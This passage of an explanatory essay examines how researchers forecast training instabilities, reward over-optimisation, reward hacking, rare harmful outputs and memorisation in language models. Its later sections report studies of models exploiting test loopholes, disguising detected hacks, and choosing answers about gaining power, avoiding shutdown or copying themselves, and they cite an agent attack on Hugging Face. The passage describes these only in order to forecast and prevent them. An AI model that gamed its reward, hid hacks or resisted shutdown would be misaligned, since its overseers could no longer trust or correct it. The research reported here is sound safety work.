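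One of the failures they reproduced was attention-logit growth. Each comparison of a query with a key gives a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. Logits of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%. If both logits become ten times larger, the weights are 99.995% and 0.005%, so one token contributes almost nothing. Small changes in the queries and keys then hardly affect the weights, which leaves training with little information for correcting them.

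Wortsman and colleagues found that the logits grew because the queries and keys became larger, not because they lined up more closely. They suspected the cause was that queries and keys are multiplied together, so doubling both quadruples the logit. Other researchers had already seen this failure in a 22-billion-parameter image-recognition model.

Query-key normalisation (QK-Norm) prevents the growth by rescaling the queries and keys. If each then has d numbers with a typical size of 1, its length is √d. The dot product of a query and a key then cannot exceed d, and the logit, which is the dot product divided by √d, cannot exceed √d. When d is 64, the limit is 8, apart from any learned scale factor.

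The other failure was output-logit divergence, which affects the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ)/Z,

where yᵢ is its score and Z is the sum of e^y over all tokens. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to hold the scores at any particular level. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, they became very negative at a learning rate of 0.1, and training failed near the end.

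The remedy, z-loss, adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss. This penalty is negligible when log Z is 1, but it grows to 1 if log Z drifts to −100, which pushes log Z strongly back towards zero. Both remedies came from earlier work on large models and also worked in the small ones, which is good evidence that the small models were failing for the same reasons.

Without QK-Norm, training diverged at lower learning rates as models grew. With QK-Norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate than smaller ones, especially when they had more layers. Models trained with µP still needed QK-Norm at high learning rates.

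### A forecast of divergence

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a training failure. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve relating this logit to model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size they planned to train, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-Norm and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the predicted value.

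They had found the threshold of 10,000 by watching runs fail, so they also tested it directly. They forced the attention logits in a model with 10 million parameters to various sizes. The model's loss got worse at around 1,000. By 10,000, the loss was worse than that of a simple model that predicts each token from only the one before it.

This forecast was tested by experiment, but it covered only one run and a small increase in model size. The new model was four times as large as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The run's learning rate was also more than 80 times the one Meta chose for OPT-175B. The study concerns slow divergence and does not forecast when fast spikes will occur.

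The same approach uncovered an unexpected problem. Before AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradients, it adds a tiny constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. For a steady gradient of size g, the update is therefore proportional to g/(g + ε), which is almost 1 if g is much larger than ε. If g is also 10⁻⁸, the update is half as large as intended, and if g is 10⁻⁹, it is about a tenth as large.

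Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and were approaching 10⁻⁸, the default value of ε in the AdamW optimizer. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ gave their 4.8-billion-parameter model a better loss at a learning rate of 0.3. This fault could easily have gone unnoticed, as could a learning rate that is slightly too low.

### Kimi K2's warning from a smaller run

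Moonshot AI saw warning signs of instability in a smaller run before it trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The company wanted to use the Muon optimiser because, in its earlier tests, models trained with Muon had learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), attention logits quickly passed 1,000 in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The team knew that logits this large usually lead to spikes in the loss and sometimes to divergence.

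They could not use QK-Norm because their form of attention never computes the full keys when the finished model runs. Instead they developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. Attention runs in many parallel heads, each with its own weights. After every training step, QK-Clip looks at the largest logit S in each head. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, both sets of weights are halved and the logit falls to 100. (Some weights that several heads share need a slightly different rule.)

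Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. Its largest logits rose to 100, stayed there for a while, and settled at lower values after about 30% of training. Nobody trained the full model without QK-Clip, so we can't be certain that training would have failed, but the trial run gave good reason to expect instability. *Motif 3* (2026) has since adopted the method with the same threshold for its main training run.

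The threshold of 100 is a cautious choice, not a general limit. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. More than two dozen of its heads exceeded 100. Developers can therefore use the logits as a warning sign, but they have to work out the safe limit for each design.

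### Using the expected shape of the loss curve

Developers also watch the loss itself. *K2-V2* (2025) compared each loss with the recent median and flagged unusually large jumps as spikes. Most spikes came in the first 40% of training. Such a rule can miss a slow drift, because the median drifts too.

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used smaller models to predict a larger model's loss throughout training. They divided each run's losses by that run's final loss and plotted the results against the fraction of training completed. Under the right conditions, models of different sizes followed almost the same curve. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.30 halfway through and 3.00 at the end, a ratio of 1.10. A larger model that will finish at 2.50 should then be at about 2.75 halfway through. A loss of 2.85 at that point may indicate a problem.

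The curves match if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

τ = B/(ηλD),

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. If D doubles, for example, halving the weight decay keeps τ the same.

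Bergsma and colleagues used this method on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 234 tokens per parameter. Even after smoothing, the model's loss didn't visibly rise until after 90% of training. When they compared the loss with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that it had begun to drift at about 60%, some 126 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The drift was caused by a numerical error that appeared only at certain batch sizes, in the code that calculated the loss. They fixed the error and restarted training from a point before the drift, and the new run followed the expected curve.

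The comparison apparently helped them find the cause of a problem they had already noticed, although continuous monitoring could have revealed it sooner. Monitoring requires an estimate of the final loss, which is unknown during a run. Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by matching the curves between 25% and 50% of training, so this version of the check is of little use in the first half of a run. The check can also raise false alarms. Some of their larger models drifted from the curve late in training because they fit the training text unusually well, while their loss on held-out text was as expected.

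The method has since worked on larger models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports nearly identical curves for four models with 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, all trained on 22 trillion tokens. The smallest therefore had more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as the largest dense one, so the conditions for matching curves may be looser than the 2025 study suggests.

### Failures that developers still miss

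Large runs still fail in ways developers do not foresee. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The engineers traced the first divergence to the numerical precision used to add up gradients for the output layer. They never found the cause of the second, and cut the planned training to 20 trillion tokens. They later saw that values in the early layers had started growing unusually at around 7.5 trillion tokens, long before the second divergence, but could not establish that this had caused it.

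DeepSeek also reports "notable instability challenges" in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its system automatically detects a spike, rolls training back a short way and temporarily changes how it updates the part of the model that chooses which experts to use. DeepSeek found that this added almost no overhead to the whole training run. A developer who can recover this easily has less reason to forecast each spike.

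Better monitoring can help too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in the whole run and attributes this partly to detailed measurements of the optimiser and the experts. One problem the team caught was that experts could stop contributing even while the statistics on how often the model used them looked healthy, so tracking usage alone can miss the failure.

Google and Meta in 2022, and Nvidia in 2026, had strong financial reasons to prevent training failures. Their difficulties fit the explanation that labs lacked knowledge rather than motivation, as does the flawed 2020 scaling law. However, Wortsman and colleagues made progress using only fairly small models.

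### What harmful behaviour has in common with a failed run

Attention-logit growth was well suited to prediction because researchers could induce it with little compute, measure a quantity that rose before the failure, and detect the failure soon after it occurred. Harmful behaviour only partly shares these features.

Researchers can provoke some kinds of harm in small models, such as toxic text, since even a weak model can produce insults. Dangerous skills are harder to provoke, because no known setting makes a tiny model capable of planning a cyberattack. The closest equivalent to raising the learning rate may be Snell and colleagues' finetuning method, which could forecast only a short way ahead. Researchers also have to show that the behaviour they provoked has the same cause as the one they fear. Wortsman's team could do this by applying the same remedies to small and large models. But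 a model deliberately trained to cause harm may behave badly for different reasons from one that turns harmful during ordinary training.

Researchers can find a warning sign for dangerous tasks at which small models occasionally succeed, as they did on OpenAI's programming problems, but other dangerous tasks may have no such sign. It is also hard to know what level of a warning sign should cause alarm. Researchers learned that attention logits above 10,000 put training at risk by letting many small models fail, which harmed nobody, but they cannot let models cause real disasters to learn which measurements precede them.

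The biggest difference between instabilities and hazards is how easily developers can detect them. The computer calculates the loss at every training step, so a diverging run is soon obvious. The faults that stayed hidden for longer still showed up in numbers the developer could record. An automatic classifier can score toxic text almost as quickly. But a dangerous skill stays hidden until someone tests for it, and a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not show up in a test of a thousand. The developer may first learn of it from a user it has harmed, and restoring an earlier checkpoint will not undo that harm.

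## Reinforcement learning: forecasting gains and forecasting over-optimisation

The forecasts so far mostly concern pretraining, the initial training on text. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem. For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

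Researchers have published laws for how much a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL) and for how too much RL makes it worse. Readers can therefore compare a forecast of success with a forecast of failure within the same kind of training.

### The growing cost of RL

DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) for RL on its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A tenfold increase on DeepSeek's share would bring RL to more than a third of pretraining compute, too much for trial and error at full scale.

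Developers had no equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws to guide this spending. Khatri and his colleagues, who did most of their work at Meta, described the choice of RL methods as "more art than science". Each company published a recipe that had worked for its own model, and nobody could say which recipes would keep producing gains with ten times the compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct, on 1,000 maths problems held out from training. They found that it followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

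R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose that R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.525 after 30,000 and 0.57 after 90,000. If B were 2, the pass rate would reach 0.57 after 30,000 GPU-hours, but it would still never exceed 0.6.

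The ceiling matters because a recipe that learns quickly may also stop improving early. The table compares this example with an invented recipe with a ceiling of 0.5 and a C_mid of only 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.6 | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 250,000 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

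A developer who compared the two recipes at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, where small batches did better early on but levelled off lower. They also found that computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of their basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Several popular adjustments, such as different ways of normalising the rewards, mainly changed how fast the model learned.

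The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The fitted ceiling had varied by up to 0.015 either way across three repeats of a smaller run, so the researchers put their margin of error at 0.02.

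The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

The forecast was accurate, but it extrapolated from the first half of a run to only twice the compute in the same run. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from separate, much smaller models. Khatri and colleagues' method is therefore more useful for rejecting a poor recipe early than for predicting a model's performance before its RL begins. They also held the model and the training problems fixed in each fit, so a curve fitted to one model does not give the ceiling of a larger one.

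The method also requires the training recipe to remain stable. The paper's basic recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the system was cutting off more than 10% of answers for being too long. A curve fitted before that point would have forecast gains that did not occur.

Forecasts across model sizes are starting to appear. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in training compute, as they do in pretraining.

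### Gains outside the training problems

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on problems of the same kind as those in training. A company also wants to know how RL on maths will affect a model's performance on other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one version on maths problems and another on maths and coding problems, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

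The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across all the tests, but more erratic for coding and planning. Averages were steadier than individual tests, as in pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the quality of the fit did not show which would predict later scores better. After that, the version of the model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while the other version levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

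In the example with a ceiling of 0.6, a test at twice the compute may not distinguish the curve from a straight line. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line, on a logarithmic scale of compute, that matches the curve's height and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours. At 20,000 GPU-hours, the line gives a pass rate of 0.502 and the curve gives 0.500, a difference far too small to measure. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the line gives 0.62, which is above the ceiling, and the curve gives 0.57.

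Cheng and colleagues also trained one of Google's Gemma models on the same maths problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one got better while the other got worse. So even for harmless skills, the side effects of RL were harder to predict than its intended effect.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

In mathematics, a correct final answer is a fairly good sign that the model has done what the developer wanted, but a high score from a reward model is a less reliable one. If people usually preferred the longer of two answers in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is always better, and RL will then produce longer and longer answers. This problem is called over-optimisation, which means training a model so far towards a high measured reward that the quality the reward was supposed to represent falls. Gao,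 Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers needed a measure of true quality to plot its fall, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

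They optimised the language model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite, without changing any weights. In RL, the reward changes the weights. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the model's answers with the KL divergence, which is zero if the model answers exactly as it did at the start and grows as its choice of answers departs from the original. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward was

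d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for RL.

The constant α describes the early improvement, and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Each method has its own fitted values.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, beyond which the model's answers are worse than before optimisation. In general, the peak is at α/(2β), halfway to the point where the gain disappears. A developer who saw only the measured reward would not notice the decline, because that reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

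These constants make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would require sampling about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 answers, or d = 3.2, and already saw over-optimisation.

With RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that value. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at 2.7 and the gain is gone by 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing d between the methods, because RL moves much further from the original model for the same improvement.

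The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and only then ran the experiment with 60,000, so the formula gave a "true advance prediction". Although the number of answers grew sixtyfold, d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was fairly short. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let the researchers predict the peak quality for different sizes. Strangely, they found no satisfactory formula for the measured reward, although it is much easier to observe.

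The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. If this held more widely, a developer could use a small model to find the safe stopping point for a larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Later work suggests that the RL formula also holds outside OpenAI's set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge the answers in place of a gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

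### The law of failure came first

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling law for over-optimisation in October 2022, three years before Khatri and colleagues published theirs for gains. That order does not fit easily with a simple version of the incentive explanation. Gao and colleagues also gave safety as a motive. They wanted to predict how far a developer could safely optimise against a learned reward, and thought that better theories of the problem could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment in future systems.

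Over-optimisation also makes the product worse. The researchers used the same setting as InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and mention that in other experiments in that setting, optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Training past the peak also wastes compute. The first half of the curve also forecasts gains, so the law was useful for improving models as well as for avoiding harm.

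The law of gains was published late, which fits the incentive explanation quite well. Developers had less need for it while RL was cheap, and the large study came after the cost had risen. But publication dates are weak evidence, since a company may have had an unpublished law of gains for years.

The 2022 study shows that labs sometimes forecast failures as well as successes. But they may forecast only the failures that customers would notice. Testing this would require a failure that harms other people while the product still pleases its users.

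### The missing gold reward

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in quality because they had defined quality in advance with a gold reward. A developer training a real chatbot has no gold reward. It can pay people to rate the answers, but this takes many ratings, and the raters can be mistaken. In an earlier experiment that the 2022 study cites, for example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not.

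Their experiment therefore covers errors in copying the raters' judgments but not errors in the judgments themselves. Errors in the judgments are more worrying for many hazards, because a model that deceives its raters gets a high reward. Gao and colleagues also expected that their laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and advised caution in extrapolating.

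Four years later the gold reward is still artificial. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller ones of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of human preference data can support. Their answer is that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

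√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is smaller than log M, the developer is stopping too early. If it is larger, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making the answers worse.

Under this law, extra data improves quality very slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak quality well, but in one set of runs plain log M fitted almost as well (it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the formula), so the square root is less certain than the good fit suggests. They also derived the square-root form mathematically under simplified assumptions, which gives some reason to prefer it. They left testing with real human preferences to future work.

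### Forecasting reward hacking

Programming tasks partly solve the problem of the missing gold reward. A developer can reward a model for passing an incomplete set of tests and use a complete set to check whether its programs work. The model is reward hacking if it passes the incomplete set by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, deliberately leaving three loopholes in the tests. One let the model pass by returning an object that tested as equal to anything. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps, then fell to 0.12.

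The researchers looked for a warning sign by asking the model, at different stages of training, whether a program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why the tests might accept a wrong one. The model became better at answering these questions before it began to hack regularly. When a version rarely hacked but scored highly on the questions, the model hacked often later in training. The score can therefore warn of hacking, as attention logits warn of a diverging run, but a developer can measure it only after RL has begun.

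*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), from Google Research and the University of Illinois, forecasts the onset of hacking before the RL run. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploit a loophole. Some models that hacked more often before RL took longer to reach onset, so the initial hacking rate alone is not a reliable predictor. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected when onset occurred.

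The simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that the model will solve each programming problem, hack it or do something else. It does not use the model's weights. At every simulated step, it draws some answers at random and adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. A successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

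Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The typical error was 11.3%, or about 11 steps if hacking took over at step 100. The forecasts also ranked the recipes by risk in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict its other runs gave a larger error of 23.5%, probably because individual runs vary so much.

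They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. In real runs, this order let the model train for almost twice as long before hacking took over, and it also improved honest performance. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

SimHack uses smaller models to predict a harmful behaviour before training, and Deng and colleagues checked its forecasts against real runs. They collected data from 325 runs using about 9,000 GPU-hours, which is little compute for a large developer. The work suggests that some hazard forecasts were missing because few people had tried to make them. However, these forecasts also help the developer, since a model that cheats on its tests is less useful for programming.

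The method requires the small and large models to train on the same pool of problems, and the reference runs must already contain the loopholes. Deng and colleagues tested it on two loopholes and a sevenfold increase in model size. Other kinds of hacking may need separate forecasts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six different biases in a reward and found that hacking began at very different times depending on the bias. Developers also can't count on larger models to eliminate hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking became less common as models grew, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the best reward design and clean data.

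SimHack also depends on a detector that recognises each hack. Deng and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that developers cannot close every loophole in advance. They also cite earlier research in which models penalised for detected hacks learned to disguise them. If the detector mistakes a disguised hack for a correct answer, the simulator will learn from it as a success and may forecast a safe run.

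## Forecasting harmful behaviour: rare outputs, memorisation and dangerous skills

SimHack forecasts when cheating will become common in a model's answers. Other harmful behaviour is harder to forecast. A model may give a dangerous answer to one request in a million, or memorise one person's private details from trillions of training tokens. A dangerous skill may not yet exist in any model that researchers can test.

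### One failure in a million

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million. If a developer tests it on 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.1%. If the public then sends it a billion requests, it will fail about 1,000 times. The developer would have to test about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure before release.

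In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, learned more from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability. This is the probability that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks harmless in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001. A probability can reveal a tendency that doesn't show up in a single answer, which is much the same reason OpenAI used pass rates in its forecast of working code.

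Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The worst of n queries should then have an elicitation probability of around Q(n), and Jones and colleagues found that

−log Q(n) ≈ K × n^−v,

where K and v are positive constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

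For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or to three quarters of its earlier value. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
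| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

The developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers in the test, but could expect that, within a billion queries, someone would find one that produces a harmful answer once in every 12 attempts.

### Why the highest values follow a pattern

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three distributions. In the tail of one of them, the Gumbel distribution, values become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up. If each extra point makes a query ten times rarer, the highest score in a sample ten times as large should be one point higher.

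To use this result, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, although the theory allows two other kinds. They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with scaling laws for loss. Searching more queries for one that works is a little like training for longer, and the loss, which is also a negative log probability, falls as a power law during training. The method is therefore partly derived from theory and partly based on a pattern fitted to data.

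### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the same models before post-training.

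Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all the combinations tested, the share was 72%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

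Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. But a model can give the same information in many wordings, so Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. Sampling whole answers takes much more compute. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query, so a test of 1,000 queries would require at least 100,000 answers.

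The team also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model for its own use, and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer across prompts were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had led the model to choose the misaligned answer, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The questions were also artificial, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

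The forecasts covered deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a jump of six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the method that far because measuring the true answer would be too expensive. The forecasts also apply only to a model that already exists. A developer can use them to estimate what will happen when more people use that model, but not how the next model will behave, since it may have a different tail.

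### Prompts that the test does not contain

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt entirely. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the Gumbel method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

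A better formula may not solve this, because a model's scores on common prompts may carry too little information to forecast its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast's error, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce it.

This kind of training can make the model more dangerous. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Training only for forecast accuracy improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then allowed only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk. With this restriction, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, making a typical error about eight times smaller, and the model became much less likely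 to leak the password.

The results on real toxic prompts were weaker. The first training runs ruined the models' replies, so their forecasts don't show that the method works on a usable model. A gentler version left a 0.6-billion-parameter model answering normally. It improved the forecast on 33 of 40 sets of prompts and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, making a typical error a little more than half its previous size.

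The method also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, which is the work that forecasting is supposed to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they used a password instead of dangerous chemistry because repeating Anthropic's tests would have required releasing material that could help someone cause harm. The same risk makes it harder for outsiders to check hazard forecasts.

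### Which passages a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, including private information. A developer that discovers this in a finished model may have to discard the model, so it has a financial reason to know in advance. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise.

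"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" uses the passages a smaller model memorised to forecast which ones the largest model would memorise. It studies the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. A passage counts as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from it, produces the next 32 exactly. Precision is the share of forecast passages that the largest model did memorise, and recall is the share of the largest model's memorised passages that the forecast included.

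| Parameters of the smaller model | Share of the large model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | about 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | about 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | about 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | about 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |

A developer worried about privacy mainly needs high recall, because a missed passage might lead it to pay for a large model that leaks private data, while a false alarm might lead it to abandon a cheap trial run. If the large model memorised 1,000 private passages, a trial with the 1.4-billion-parameter model would miss about 446 of them. Even a trial that used more than half as much compute as the large model would miss about 205.

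Biderman and colleagues also tried to forecast memorisation from unfinished versions of the large model. If this worked, a developer could put sensitive text at the start of training, check early whether the model had memorised it, and stop the run if so. After 16% of training, recall was only 50%. It reached 81% after 72% of training and 92% after 86%, but by then stopping the run would save little compute. An earlier draft reported substantially higher recall for these partial runs because of an error in the analysis code.

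The forecasts also did not improve with compute along the straight line that scaling laws usually follow on a logarithmic plot, so it was hard to work out from a few small trials how large a trial would be enough.

Tests on small models can be even more misleading about larger ones. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training on supercomputers, models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of 200 documents after up to six passes through them. Two models with 70 billion parameters memorised 47% and 67% after six passes. A model with 405 billion parameters could already recite more than 10% of a comparison set of documents before the experiment began.

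### Totals are easier to forecast than passages

Researchers have had more success predicting how much a model memorises overall. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a formula for the success of a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given text was in the training data. The attack works almost perfectly on a large model trained on very little text. Its success falls along an S-shaped curve towards random guessing as the amount of text grows relative to the model's capacity. The researchers tested the formula's predictions on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

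*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports scaling laws for how much a model memorises in total and how quickly. Larger models memorised sequences faster, even when the training data was random, with no patterns to learn.

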